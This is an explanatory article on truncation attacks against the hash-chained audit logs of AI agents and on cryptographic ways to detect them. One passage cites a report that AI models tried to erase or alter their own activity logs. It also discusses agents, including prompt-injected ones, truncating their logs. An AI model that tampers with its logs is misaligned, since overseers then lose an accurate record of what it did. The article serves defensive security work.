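# Truncation attacks on the audit trails of AI agents, and how to detect them

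## What is a truncation attack on an agent's audit trail?

A truncation attack deletes the newest entries of an audit trail and leaves the older ones unchanged. An audit trail, or log, is an ordered record of what a system did, with one entry for each action or decision. The shortened log contains nothing false and still passes the usual integrity checks. An AI agent is a language model that software connects to tools so that it can run commands, query databases or send messages on someone's behalf. An agent may take thousands of actions in a session, and when one does damage, investigators use the audit trail to find out which one it was and who allowed it.

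The attack is older than AI agents. *A New Approach to Secure Logging* (Ma and Tsudik, 2008) describes it for ordinary computer logs, and all three earlier secure-logging designs that the paper compares with its own were vulnerable to it. Agents complicate the problem because the program whose actions are logged may itself be able to write to the log.

### What the trail holds and who keeps it

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard format for agents' logs, arguing that none exists yet. It is an Internet-Draft, a non-binding proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It sorts entries into seven types: tool calls, tool responses, decisions, delegations to other agents, escalations to a human, errors, and lifecycle events such as the start of a session. Each entry includes the agent's identity, a time, an outcome and a link to the previous entry. For systems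 that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects another afterwards with the result. Truncating the log between these two entries leaves an approved action with no recorded outcome.

Others want more context in each entry. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses eight fields: the action the model proposed, the policy checks on it, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the sources the agent had consulted, the versions of the code involved, and the agent that delegated the task, if there was one. It leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because that varies between providers and partly because providers may forbid customers to log it. An IETF architecture draft similarly requires each record to link intent, delegation, authorization and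 execution. These links matter because the harm usually comes from a sequence of events. An entry showing that an agent deleted a database is much more informative beside the entry for the document that contained the instruction.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses "audit trail" more broadly, to also cover how an organization chose, trained, tested and approved a model. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and the bank's reviewers need to know which model version was running, with which prompts and settings, and who had approved it. Truncation works the same way on both kinds of record.

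The logger is the program that writes the entries. Sharif's draft permits the agent itself to be the logger at the two lowest levels of trust, but Sharif warns that the agent could then omit or alter entries about its own actions. Above those levels, Sharif recommends a separate component, such as a gateway that the agent's requests pass through. *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for agents, goes further and keeps the log off the agent's machine. Its service adds one row for every login outcome and every decision about a tool, and the software that runs the agent holds no keys.

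The log can be stored in a local file, a database or an append-only store, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes. Sharif's draft suggests keeping two copies, a searchable one for daily work and an append-only one run by somebody other than the agent's operator. The draft estimates that a busy agent that writes 10,000 entries a day produces 10 to 20 megabytes, so copying the whole log elsewhere takes little bandwidth or storage. But a designer can't assume that the connection will never drop or that every later reader will trust the recipient.

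Those readers include system administrators, who read old entries after a break-in to work out how the attacker got in and what damage was done, as Dörre and Ottenhues note in their work on the logging service used by many Linux distributions. Emirdag (2026), in *SCITT AI Agent Execution*, another Internet-Draft, considers regulators, courts and insurers as readers. The verifier is the person or program that checks whether the log is the true one. In many disputes, the verifier receives the log from the party whose conduct is in question.

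An attacker most wants to delete the newest entries because they describe the attack. Ma and Tsudik observe that an intruder would naturally delete the messages the machine wrote just before the break-in, since those may show how it happened. In an agent incident, the last entries hold the harmful action and the steps that led to it. Older entries are mostly routine, and some have probably reached a backup or a reader already. Leaving them in place also helps the attacker, because a log with weeks of ordinary history attracts less suspicion than an empty one.

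### Hashes, keys, chains and trees

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which most of these systems use, produces 32 bytes. The same input always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share a hash. Anyone can compute a hash without a secret, so matching hashes show that two pieces of data match but not who produced them.

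Proving who wrote a message requires a key. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone who holds the key can check the tag, but can also forge one. A digital signature avoids this problem by using two keys. The signer keeps the private key, and everyone else checks signatures with the public key. Either method authenticates the data it covers.

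In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Write *e*ᵢ for the content of the *i*-th entry, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. The hash of the *i*-th entry is then

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ),

where *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. If someone alters the third entry, its hash changes, so the link stored in the fourth entry no longer matches. An attacker who wants to hide the edit has to recompute every hash from there to the end. The hash of the newest entry is the head, and it depends on everything before it. A verifier starts at the first entry, recomputes the hashes in order and reports the first mismatch. All the links point backwards, which is why a chain on its own does not reveal that its last entries are missing, a weakness that *CATP* (2026), a local authorization and logging tool for agents, demonstrated on its own log.

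In a Merkle tree, the logger hashes each entry, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, the logger supplies one neighbouring hash for each round of pairing, which means three hashes for eight entries and about twenty for a million. A similarly short list of hashes, called a consistency proof, can show that a newer tree begins with the same entries as an older one.

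A checkpoint is a short authenticated statement of the log's number of entries and its head or root at a given moment. Anchoring a checkpoint means giving it to a party, or writing it to a medium, that the attacker does not control.

### Truncation and its neighbours

Truncation is the deletion of one or more consecutive entries from the end of a log, up to and including the whole log. *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, a thesis from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives nearly the same definition and lists detecting truncation among the major difficulties in designing schemes to protect logs.

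In the extreme case, an attacker deletes the entire log and claims that logging never started. The verifier must then also determine whether a log ever existed. Ma and Tsudik address this by registering each log with a trusted server when it opens, so that its later absence is evidence of deletion.

In a tail replacement, the attacker truncates the log and then writes different entries in place of the deleted ones. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI agents that design genetic sequences, notes that someone with administrative control could rewrite its log from a chosen point and recompute the chain. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, mentions the case where the attacker replaces the entire chain. Tail replacement can be harder than truncation because, if each entry carries its own MAC or signature, the attacker needs the key to write convincing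 substitutes but only write access to the file to delete entries.

Rewinding, or rollback, means restoring an older, valid copy of the log together with the keys and counters stored beside it, for instance from a virtual machine snapshot. If an attacker only cuts the log from eight entries to four, a counter on the machine still reads eight, and anyone who checks it can detect the cut. After a rewind, the counter also reads four, so the same check finds no mismatch.

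Editing an old entry is a different attack from truncation, and hash chains expose it well unless the attacker recomputes the links. In tests on synthetic workloads, Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every edit, deletion, reordering and fork (a fork shows different histories to different readers), with no false alarms. However, they describe the chain as revealing the removal of the newest entries only if somebody holds an entry later than those that remain. A detection rate for "deletion" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the verifier had available to compare with the log.

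Truncation also differs from never recording an action. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) separates the integrity of a log from its completeness, and shows that an omitted action changes neither the signed entries nor any checkpoint of them, so everything still verifies. It also cites an experiment on the log that an agent's harness, the software that runs the agent, keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, but a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The sample is small and mixes two kinds of fault, so it does not measure truncation. A truncated entry's hash went into every later head, and a copy of one of those heads may survive, whereas an action that was never recorded leaves no such trace.

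Cryptography can at most detect a truncation attack. Schneier and Kelsey pointed out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) that no cryptographic method can stop someone from deleting entries. Preventing deletion takes write-once hardware or a paper printout.

### Who could cut the log

The older literature is mostly about an outsider who takes over the logging machine at a particular moment. Ma and Tsudik assume that this attacker knows none of the machine's secrets beforehand and obtains the key in use at the time of the break-in. From then on the attacker controls what the machine writes, and Schneier and Kelsey concede that no security measure can protect those entries. A defender can hope to protect only the entries written before the takeover.

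An operator with administrator rights is harder to deal with because there is no moment of break-in. The operator may have had every key since the first day and can choose when to alter the log. The uses Schneier and Kelsey listed for their scheme include a computer whose controller wants to rewrite history. Agents give operators new reasons to do so. In one scenario in *Agent Flight Recorder*, one company's agent delegates a task to another company's agent, and the two companies then dispute whether an action was authorized. In the released version of *BioFirewall*, the log and its verifier are under the same administrative control, and the paper acknowledges that the chain therefore catches accidents and unprivileged tampering but misses a rewrite by the administrator. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that an append-only log inside the operator's domain still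 requires the reader to trust the operator.

An agent that can write to its own log is a possible attacker. According to *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says* (The Straits Times, October 2026), OpenAI acknowledged in late August 2026 that its models had sometimes tried, without success, to alter or erase their activity logs in internal tests. An agent usually has fewer rights than an administrator and may hold no keys, but it needs only write access to the file to truncate it. It could also do so without intending to conceal anything. For example, an agent asked to free disk space could delete the end of its log along with other files.

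These attackers can overlap. An outsider may plant an instruction in a document the agent reads (a prompt injection) and so act with the agent's permissions without taking over the machine. Different attackers also call for different defences, since a logger outside the agent's reach, as in *aiAuthZ*, protects the trail from the agent but not from an administrator who runs the logger.

### The eight-entry example

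Suppose a coding agent has the job of tidying up a test database. Its log is a hash chain of eight entries:

- e1: the session starts.
- e2: the agent reads the request.
- e3: it lists the available databases.
- e4: it makes a backup of the test database.
- e5: it opens a web page that contains a planted instruction.
- e6: it asks for wider access and gets it.
- e7: it deletes a table of live customer data.
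- e8: it reports that the task is complete.

Right after e6, the logger sends a checkpoint to a party outside the attacker's control, and that party keeps it. The checkpoint records that the log has six entries and that its head is h6, the hash of e6. The logger sends no more checkpoints. Some time after e8, an attacker changes the log in one of three ways.

| Case | What the attacker does | Log that the verifier receives | Entries | Head |
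|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deletes e5 to e8 | e1 to e4 | 4 | h4 |
| B | Deletes e7 and e8 | e1 to e6 | 6 | h6 |
| C | Deletes e5 to e8 and writes four new entries | e1 to e4, then e5′ to e8′ | 8 | h8′ |

Cases A and B are truncations, and case C is a tail replacement. In case C, the attacker computes the new hashes correctly and has whatever keys the new entries need, so every link in the chain matches. The verifier has never seen this log before and has no other copy. The attacker can change anything on the logging machine but cannot change the checkpoint.

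## Why does a hash chain not show that its last entries are missing?

Each link in a hash chain lets a verifier check the entry before it, but the newest entry has no link after it. If an attacker deletes that entry, or any run of entries ending with it, the links among the remaining entries stay intact, and a verifier without a checkpoint accepts the shortened log.

### Every prefix of a valid chain is valid

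A prefix of a log is its first *k* entries, for any *k* from zero up to the full length. To see why a prefix passes, it helps to write out the verifier's loop. Let *p*ᵢ be the link stored in entry *i*. The logger sets it to *h*ᵢ₋₁, so the chain rule becomes *h*ᵢ = H(*p*ᵢ ‖ *e*ᵢ). The verifier does the following:

1. Set a running hash to the starting value *h*₀.
2. Take the next entry. If its link differs from the running hash, report a break at this entry and stop.
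3. Otherwise, hash the link and the content together, make the result the new running hash, and return to step 2.
4. When no entries are left, accept the log. The running hash is now the head.

A log of *n* entries is valid if *p*ᵢ = *h*ᵢ₋₁ for every *i* from 1 to *n*. The *i*-th condition involves only entry *i* and the entries before it, so if someone deletes every entry after the *k*-th, the first *k* conditions still hold. The verifier checks only those conditions on the shorter log, so the shorter log is valid. This is true even when *k* is zero, so an empty file also passes.

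Real verifiers do more at each step. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026), another Internet-Draft, specifies six checks for each line of a log of signed entries. The verifier parses the line, confirms that it has the required fields, rebuilds the bytes that the logger signed, checks the signature, compares the link with the hash of the previous line, and confirms that the public key is the expected one. None of these checks depends on a later line, so the proof still applies.

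Improving the verification loop can't fix this. If an agent stops after four entries, its honest log is byte-for-byte identical to a longer log that an attacker has cut back to those four entries. A program that reads only the file must return the same result for both, so it can't reject the truncated log without also rejecting the honest one. *BioFirewall* notes that "every prefix of a valid chain is itself a valid chain", so its verifier can also take a head and an entry count stored elsewhere.

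Ending every session with an end-of-session entry only slightly limits where an attacker can cut the log. A log that stops at e4 would look unfinished, but a session that crashed or is still running also lacks a closing entry, and the verifier needs some other source to rule those out. When a log covers many sessions, the attacker can also cut it back to the end of an earlier session, so that it still ends with a valid closing entry.

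### The three cases with no checkpoint

In case A, the verifier receives e1 to e4, finds that every link matches, and computes h4 as the head. The log contains no reference to the web page or the customer table, so it looks like the record of an agent that made a backup and then stopped.

Case B also passes, though a human reader might be more suspicious. The log ends just after the agent asked for wider access and got it, which raises the question of what the agent did next. A crash right after e6 would leave the same six entries, so this ending doesn't prove that anyone deleted anything. It is still a reason to look for other evidence, such as the database's own records.

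In case C, even a verifier who remembered that the log had eight entries would find nothing wrong. The new head, h8′, differs from the original h8, but the verifier has no copy of h8 to compare it with.

### Sequence numbers, gap detection, signatures and keys

Designers often add one or more of four features to a plain hash chain. The table shows the result a verifier gets with only the log and any key needed to check it.

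| Design | Truncation | Tail replacement without the logger's key | Tail replacement with the logger's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash chain | Accepts | Accepts | No key in the design |
| Chain with sequence numbers | Accepts | Accepts | No key in the design |
| Chain with gap detection between batches | Accepts | Accepts | No key in the design |
| Chain with a signature on each entry | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |
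| Keyed chain | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts |

Sequence numbers are the simplest of these. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a Python library that records the steps of AI-assisted work and includes each event's position in its hash. If an attacker removes only e5 from the example, the numbers run 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, and the gap is obvious. In case A they run 1, 2, 3, 4, with no gap. A sequence number gives an entry's position in the log but not how many entries come after it, and the logger can't include that count because the later entries haven't been written yet. In case C, the attacker numbers the new entries from 5 to 8.

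Gap detection works on batches of entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues group events into batches that they call epochs and build a Merkle tree over each one. If *M*ₜ is the root of the tree for batch *t*, the logger computes

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁).

If someone deletes a whole batch from the middle, the next *R* points to a missing value. But batches are chained in the same way as entries, so the same proof applies. The last batch has no successor, so if it is deleted together with its root, no remaining *R* points to a missing value.

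Signing each entry helps prevent tail replacement. In Sahu's format, the logger signs each entry together with its link to the previous line, so an attacker without the private key can't write an acceptable e5′. The verifier must get the right public key from outside the log, because if it accepts whatever key the log contains, the attacker can generate a new key pair and re-sign the whole history.

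Signatures do not reveal truncation, because the remaining entries keep their original signatures and the attacker doesn't need to sign anything. Sahu's draft is inconsistent on this point. Sahu claims in the abstract that a verifier with only the records and the public key can detect the deletion of any earlier entry. In the security considerations, however, Sahu correctly acknowledges that removing the most recent entries leaves a consistent chain, and calls this a general limit of chains verified without outside evidence. The draft still does not require such evidence, because some of the intended users work on networks that can't reach an outside party.

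*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) combines two of these features. It describes a broker, a program that decides whether a coding agent's requests may go ahead, which writes a hash-chained log with a sequence number and a signature in every record. According to the paper, detecting truncation still requires a head hash or a receipt that somebody has kept. The broker also checks its chain at startup and refuses to add to a damaged log, but truncation leaves the remaining chain intact. Unless the broker has the old head stored somewhere else, it would accept the shortened log and add new records with genuine signatures, so the attacker would not need the signing key.

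A keyed chain replaces the plain hash with a MAC, so that nobody can compute a link without the secret key. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, use one to protect the memory that an agent carries from one run to the next. Their tag for entry *j* is

*h*ⱼ = HMACₖ(*j* ‖ *e*ⱼ ‖ *h*ⱼ₋₁),

where HMAC is a standard way to build a MAC from a hash function and the subscript *k* is the key. The tag covers the entry's number, its content and the previous tag.

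The security proof by Wu and colleagues shows why the key helps detect tail replacement but not truncation. Suppose an attacker without the key presents a log that the verifier accepts, and some entry in it differs from the true log. Everything before the first differing entry is genuine, so that entry's tag must cover a combination of number, content and previous tag that the logger never authenticated. The attacker has therefore forged a MAC, which nobody should be able to do without the key. This argument rules out edits, insertions, reorderings and tail replacement. It doesn't rule out truncation, because every entry left in a truncated log matches the true one. Wu and colleagues handle truncation separately, using checkpoints that authenticate the log's length, and their guarantee excludes entries written after the latest checkpoint.

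Whether a key prevents case C depends on who can read it. An agent that can only write to the file can't read the key, but an administrator who runs the logger usually can, and can then carry out case C as easily as if the chain had no key. The verifier of a keyed chain also has the key and could forge a tail, so signatures are better between parties who don't trust each other. Forward-secure keys, which the logger replaces as it goes, limit what someone who steals a key can forge.

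The documentation for OpenParallax, an agent project, warns that verification will still pass after someone removes entries from the end of the chain. *CATP* lists the same outcome among the expected results of its tests.

### The last entry can also be edited

An unkeyed chain also fails to expose edits to its newest entry. If an attacker edits an older entry, it no longer matches the link in the next entry, but the newest entry has no next entry. An attacker can change its content, leave the rest of the file alone, and all the links will still match. In designs like Nakrani's, where each entry also stores its own hash, the attacker has to recompute that hash too, which takes no secret.

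*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) explains why this matters for agents. In its system, an agent attempts each step of a job, and a separate checker that the agent can't write to decides whether the step passed. A hash-chained ledger records the verdicts. The paper's theorem on tampering says that a change to any row except the last can be detected if the attacker can't recompute the rows after the changed one. The last row holds the final verdict, so someone who wants a failed run to look like a success would edit that row, and the chain would stay consistent.

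Truncation makes this worse because it lets the attacker choose which entry comes last. In the example, an attacker could delete e8 and then edit e7 so that the agent appears to have deleted a test table. The attacker would not have to recompute any link. A signature or MAC on each entry would expose this small tail replacement if the attacker lacked the key.

Bhardwaj and colleagues also claim that a third party who has only the files from a run can confirm that every step passed. Given what they say about the last row, that can only hold if nobody altered the files after the run, or if the third party has a copy of the head from elsewhere. Their own verifier takes account of this by reporting three results separately:

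- whether the links in the chain match;
- whether the head matches a copy recorded outside the ledger;
- whether the ledger contains every attempt that a separate summary of the run claims.

The verifier also returns an error when it can't run one of these checks, so a missing outside copy of the head doesn't count as a pass. This is better than a single "verified" result, which a reader could easily take to mean that nothing is missing.

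The third check can catch some truncations. The run also has a manifest, a file written beforehand that lists the steps, so a step with no final verdict suggests that the end of the chain is missing. But the manifest doesn't list attempts. If the system reran a finished step and the attacker deleted only the entries from the second attempt, every step could still have a verdict, and the count of attempts would be the only evidence of the deletion. The manifest and the count both come from outside the chain, and they help only if the attacker can't change them too.

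### What the tamper tests measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their system on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. They tampered with it at ten positions, eight spread evenly through the log and two at the end, and ran the verifier each time. They repeated this with five versions of the system, each adding one layer to the previous version. The first two, plain logging and a structured event format, detected none of the tampering.

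| Attack | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle batches | Chain, batches and roots on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Consistent with the prefix argument, the verifier using only the chain detected edits and deletions of every event except the final one. It detected the deletion of the second-to-last event because the final event still linked to it.

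The 90% detection rate reflects the choice of ten positions, not a chain's general chance of catching a deletion. Deleting a single event picked at random from the 10,000 would have given an expected rate of 99.99%. Only one of the ten deletions was a truncation, because the other nine left later events in place. The chain did not reveal the truncation, and it would not have revealed the removal of the last 50 or 5,000 events either.

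The 100% result comes from a log with no unsealed events. The researchers used 10,000 events in batches of 100, so the logger had filled and sealed every batch before the test began. Sealing a batch means storing the hashes of its events and computing the root. The verifier could therefore compare the altered log with a stored hash of the final event. A log of 10,050 events would have ended with 50 events in an unfinished batch. Unless the logger sealed that batch early, for example during an orderly shutdown, only the chain would have protected those events.

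The result also depends on the sealed hashes surviving. The version with Merkle batches but no blockchain keeps both layers in the logging system. The simulated attacker changed the events but left the stored hashes alone. An attacker with write access to both could delete the last batch along with its hashes and root, leaving 9,900 events and 99 matching roots, which is again a valid prefix. This attack should produce different results in the table's second and third columns, because a root on a public blockchain would survive it. The test didn't include it, so both columns show 100% for deletion even though the evidence behind them differs greatly in strength.

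Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge much of this. The tamper test was a single deterministic run, they note, the rates hold only under their assumptions about what evidence survives, and detecting the loss of a log's end after a break-in requires copies stored off the machine. They are less careful in their summary of the experiment, where they credit the Merkle layer with securing the final events. That is true when the batch is complete and the attacker can't reach its hashes.

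Nakrani reports that AuditWeave's verifier, using the chain alone without any batches, caught all 500 deletions in 500 randomized trials. The mechanism is essentially the same as the one behind the 90% result above, and it can't detect the loss of the final event from the log alone. The paper doesn't give the length of the test logs or the positions of the deleted events. If the positions were uniformly random and each log had 1,000 events, there would be about a 61% chance that none of the 500 trials deleted the last event. With 100 events per log, the chance would be under 1%, so a perfect score would suggest that the test excluded the last event or that the verifier had some other record of the log's length.

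Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could recompute the whole chain after changing it, and suggests publishing the head externally as future work. Truncation is easier because the attacker has nothing to recompute. Nakrani's claim that one append-only file and the verification routine are enough to detect tampering is therefore too strong, even against an attacker who can only delete lines from the end.

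## Can the logging machine protect its own newest entries?

A machine that keeps its own log can expose the loss of entries it wrote before a break-in if it destroys certain secrets as it works. The first designs of this kind erased their old keys but left a tag in the file beside every entry, and those tags were enough for a shortened log to pass verification.

### Use a key once, then erase it

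If a logger works without outside help, its authentication key sits on the same machine as the log, and an intruder gets both. With a fixed key, the intruder could then rewrite everything. Key evolution limits the damage by replacing the key as the log grows. The logger and a trusted server first agree on a key *A*₁. For each entry *i*, the logger then does the following:

1. It authenticates the entry with the current key, *A*ᵢ.
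2. It computes the next key, *A*ᵢ₊₁ = F(*A*ᵢ), where F is a one-way function such as a hash.
3. It overwrites *A*ᵢ, so that only *A*ᵢ₊₁ remains on the machine.

A one-way function is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. The server kept *A*₁, so it can compute all the keys and check all the entries. An intruder who arrives after the eighth entry finds *A*₉ and can compute *A*₁₀ and every later key, but not *A*₈ or any earlier one. Cryptographers call this forward security, and it depends on the logger erasing each old key promptly. Schneier and Kelsey note that an intruder who gets in before the logger has replaced *A*ᵢ can still alter the *i*-th entry.

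Bellare and Yee applied the idea to logs in 1997. Their logger uses one key for a period of time, numbers the entries within the period, gives each a separate MAC, and ends the period with a special entry stating how many there were. Schneier and Kelsey changed the key after every entry and added a hash chain. If *M*ᵢ is the content of the *i*-th entry, the logger computes

*Y*ᵢ = H(*M*ᵢ ‖ *Y*ᵢ₋₁)

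*Z*ᵢ = MAC(*A*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ)

and stores *M*ᵢ, *Y*ᵢ and *Z*ᵢ together. The *Y* values form an ordinary hash chain, and each *Z* authenticates the chain up to that point. The logger also encrypts the content under a key derived from *A*ᵢ, so that an intruder can't read the old entries either. Holt later replaced the MACs with digital signatures, which let anyone with the public key check the log without asking the server.

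Key evolution helps against tail replacement. In case C, suppose the attacker breaks in after e8 and wants to replace e5 to e8 with four new entries. The new entries' MACs need the keys *A*₅ to *A*₈, which the logger has erased. A verifier who checks every MAC therefore rejects the new tail, even though the attacker holds the logger's current key.

### The old tags authenticate a shorter log

In case A, the attacker needs no key to delete e5 to e8 and leaves the rest of the file alone. The last remaining entry, e4, still has the *Y*₄ and *Z*₄ that the logger computed with the genuine *A*₄, so when the server recomputes *A*₄ and checks *Z*₄, it finds *Z*₄ correct.

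Ma and Tsudik trace the problem to the lack of a single tag that covers the whole file. *Z*₄ covers only the first four entries, so it remains valid after any later entries are deleted. The server could detect the cut if it had the expected number of entries. Ma and Tsudik argue that, without a permanent connection, it could have that number only if the machine logged at a fixed rate, which suits few systems because events arrive irregularly.

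The other two designs have the same weakness. Bellare and Yee's count reveals when entries are missing from a finished period, but an attacker can delete every period after a chosen one, and the counts for the remaining periods will still be correct. Holt's signatures stay valid on a shortened log, just as the MACs do.

Schneier and Kelsey claimed that the server would discover a deletion the next time the machine contacted it. That is right if the log continues after the cut. The fifth entry would need *A*₅, but an attacker who arrived after e8 has only *A*₉ onwards, so a new fifth entry wouldn't verify. If the log ends at e4, there is no faulty entry to find. The server then has to decide, without help from the file, whether a machine that has stopped logging is suspicious.

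Ma and Tsudik also found a flaw they call delayed detection. Schneier and Kelsey let a semi-trusted verifier, such as an auditor, check the log while it is still on the machine. The auditor recomputes the hash chain but sends the server only the last *Y* and the last *Z*. The chain uses no key, so a correct final *Z* shows only that someone with the latest key approved the chain in its present form.

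In case C, this lets the attacker's substitutes go undetected for a while. The attacker writes e5′ to e8′ and recomputes *Y*₅ to *Y*₈, but the four old MACs no longer match. Adding a ninth entry with the stolen key *A*₉ gives the log a valid final MAC, which is the only one the server checks for the auditor. The server detects the substitutions when it receives the whole log and tests each MAC, though Schneier and Kelsey never mention such a test. Until then, the auditor may act on the false entries. Holt's version avoids this because the auditor can check every signature without the server.

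### Folding every tag into one

The remedy that Ma and Tsudik propose is forward-secure sequential aggregation. The logger keeps one running tag for the whole log and erases the tag of each individual entry. In the version that uses MACs, the running tag *μ* starts as *μ*₁ = MAC(*A*₁, *M*₁), and each new entry updates it:

*μ*ᵢ = H(*μ*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ MAC(*A*ᵢ, *M*ᵢ)).

The logger then derives the next key and erases the old key, the entry's own MAC and the previous running tag. To check a log, the verifier starts from *A*₁, recomputes every key and MAC, combines the MACs in order and compares the result with the stored tag. Verification takes one key update, one MAC and one hash per entry. The running tag also saves space because it stays the same size as the log grows, whereas Ma and Tsudik estimate that Schneier and Kelsey's design needs at least 512 bits of authentication data per entry.

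Suppose again that the attacker takes over the logger after e8 and finds *A*₉ and *μ*₈. For case A, the attacker must present e1 to e4 with the matching tag *μ*₄, which can't be computed forwards without the erased keys *A*₁ to *A*₄, or backwards from *μ*₈ without reversing the hash four times. If the attacker leaves *μ*₈ in place, the verifier computes *μ*₄ from the four entries and sees that it doesn't match *μ*₈. Case B fails in the same way because the attacker doesn't have *μ*₆. Case C fails because the attacker has neither *μ*₄ nor the keys *A*₅ to *A*₈.

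The result changes if the attacker takes over earlier. The table shows what a verifier who knows *A*₁ concludes in each case.

| When the attacker takes over the logger | Secrets available at that moment | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After e8 | *A*₉, *μ*₈ | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Between e6 and e7 | *A*₇, *μ*₆ | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Before e1 | *A*₁ | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

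The second row matters most for agents. In the example, the agent gains wider access at e6 and deletes the customer table at e7. If that access extends to the logger's memory, the attacker can copy *μ*₆, let the logger keep running, and later present only the first six entries with *μ*₆ as their tag. The running tag still protects the planted instruction in e5 and the request for access in e6, which would help an investigator, but it doesn't protect the record of the deletion. Anyone with an older copy of the running tag can truncate the log the same way.

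The third row describes an operator who controls the machine from the start. Such an operator can save *A*₁ before the logger erases it and then compute a valid tag for any history of any length, so forward security gives no protection. An agent that can write to the log file but can't read the logger's keys or tag is much easier to defend against, because it can't produce a valid tag for a shorter log.

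A verifier who knows *A*₁ could also forge the tag. Ma and Tsudik therefore have the logger maintain a second running tag, with its own sequence of keys, that only the trusted server can check. A dishonest auditor who altered the log could deceive other auditors but not the server. Ma and Tsudik concede that, in this MAC version, an insider's tampering can still go undetected until the server checks the log. Their second version uses signatures. A public authority certifies the logger's key when the log opens, and anyone can then verify the log.

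### Keeping the separate tags

Erasing the separate tags makes the log harder to use. To check one entry, a verifier has to recompute the tag for the entire log. In case A, the tag doesn't match the four surviving entries, and the verifier can't tell whether someone cut the log or edited it, or confirm that those entries are genuine. A crash at the wrong moment could also cause a mismatch.

Storing each entry's MAC as well as the running tag would reopen the attack, because the folding step uses a public hash function and no key. The attacker could read the MACs of e1 to e4 from the file and fold them together to get a correct *μ*₄.

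Ma and Tsudik want a stronger property, "immutability", for logs that keep the separate tags. An aggregation scheme is immutable if nobody can feasibly combine existing tags into a new valid aggregate. The simple hash above isn't immutable, so they extended their schemes to provide this property and left the details to a longer version of the paper. Adding per-entry tags to the basic scheme without that extension removes its protection against truncation.

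### Opening and closing records

A running tag doesn't help if the attacker deletes the whole log along with the tag, so Ma and Tsudik register each log with a server. The logger gives the server its initial keys and then writes a fixed first entry, "START", authenticated with them. This registration establishes that the log exists and has at least one entry. An attacker who arrives later can't produce a valid log containing only that entry because the logger no longer has the initial keys.

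The attacker could instead claim that the registration failed because of the network. Schneier and Kelsey anticipated this excuse, so their logger sets a deadline for the server's reply. If no valid reply arrives in time, the logger writes an entry recording the failed start and closes the log, so even a failed start leaves a short file. If the server has received a registration but the machine has no file, someone has deleted the file or the storage has failed.

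Both designs also end with a closing record. The logger writes a final entry, authenticates it and erases the last key. An intruder who arrives after that finds no key and can't add a closing record to a shortened log. So if the owner says a log was properly closed but the closing record is missing, the log is incomplete. This holds even in Schneier and Kelsey's design, so the truncation weakness applies to logs that are still open.

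An agent service that runs for months may never close its log, and end-of-session entries within that log aren't a substitute for closing it. To get the benefit of a closed log for each session, the operator would have to open a separate log every time, with a new first key and a new registration.

### Hartung's definitions and attacks

Most of the early work supported its claims about truncation with informal arguments. Gunnar Hartung's thesis, *Advanced Cryptographic Techniques for Protecting Log Data*, formally defines truncation security and gives schemes that are proven to meet its definitions. Hartung found only one earlier scheme with a formal treatment of truncation, LogFAS, and its definition of security tolerated omissions. If the logger had signed three entries, an attacker who produced a valid signature for a log with only the first and third was not considered to have broken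 the scheme. Hartung's definitions typically count this as a forgery.

Hartung also found a way to detect truncation without erasing the separate signatures. The logger adds a marker to the log each time it changes its key. At verification, it must prove that it holds the current key, and the verifier works out which key that should be by counting the markers. Suppose the logger changes its key after e4 and again after e8, and the attacker then breaks in and finds the third key. If the attacker cuts the log back to e4 and the marker that follows it, the verifier counts one marker and asks for proof of the second key. The logger has already erased that key, and the attacker can't derive it from the third.

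This method doesn't protect entries written under the key that the attacker finds. The third key is valid for a log that ends anywhere in the third period, so the attacker can delete any entries from that period. Changing the key more often reduces the possible loss, and a logger that changed its key after every entry would leave very little exposed.

In the thesis, Hartung also breaks three schemes that had been published with security proofs at peer-reviewed conferences. Hartung describes four attacks and traces three of them to errors in those proofs. The fourth makes one signer's log appear to come from another, which the designers had not tried to prove impossible.

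In LogFAS, an attacker with the public key and one valid signature could forge a signature for a log with entirely different content. The forged log had to have the same number of entries as the original, so the attack couldn't shorten a log, but it could replace the last four of eight entries, as in case C.

The other two broken schemes, BM-FssAgg and AR-FssAgg, are signature versions of the running tag. Ma designed them by adapting older schemes in which every signature contained a fresh random number. To make the signatures combine, Ma derived each number from the one before. Hartung showed that this relation lets someone with enough consecutive running tags recover a secret signing key. For BM-FssAgg with the 160-bit hashes in Ma and Tsudik's prototype, the method needs at least 161 consecutive tags. An intruder who finds only the latest tag couldn't use it, but a reader who copied the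 log after every entry might be able to.

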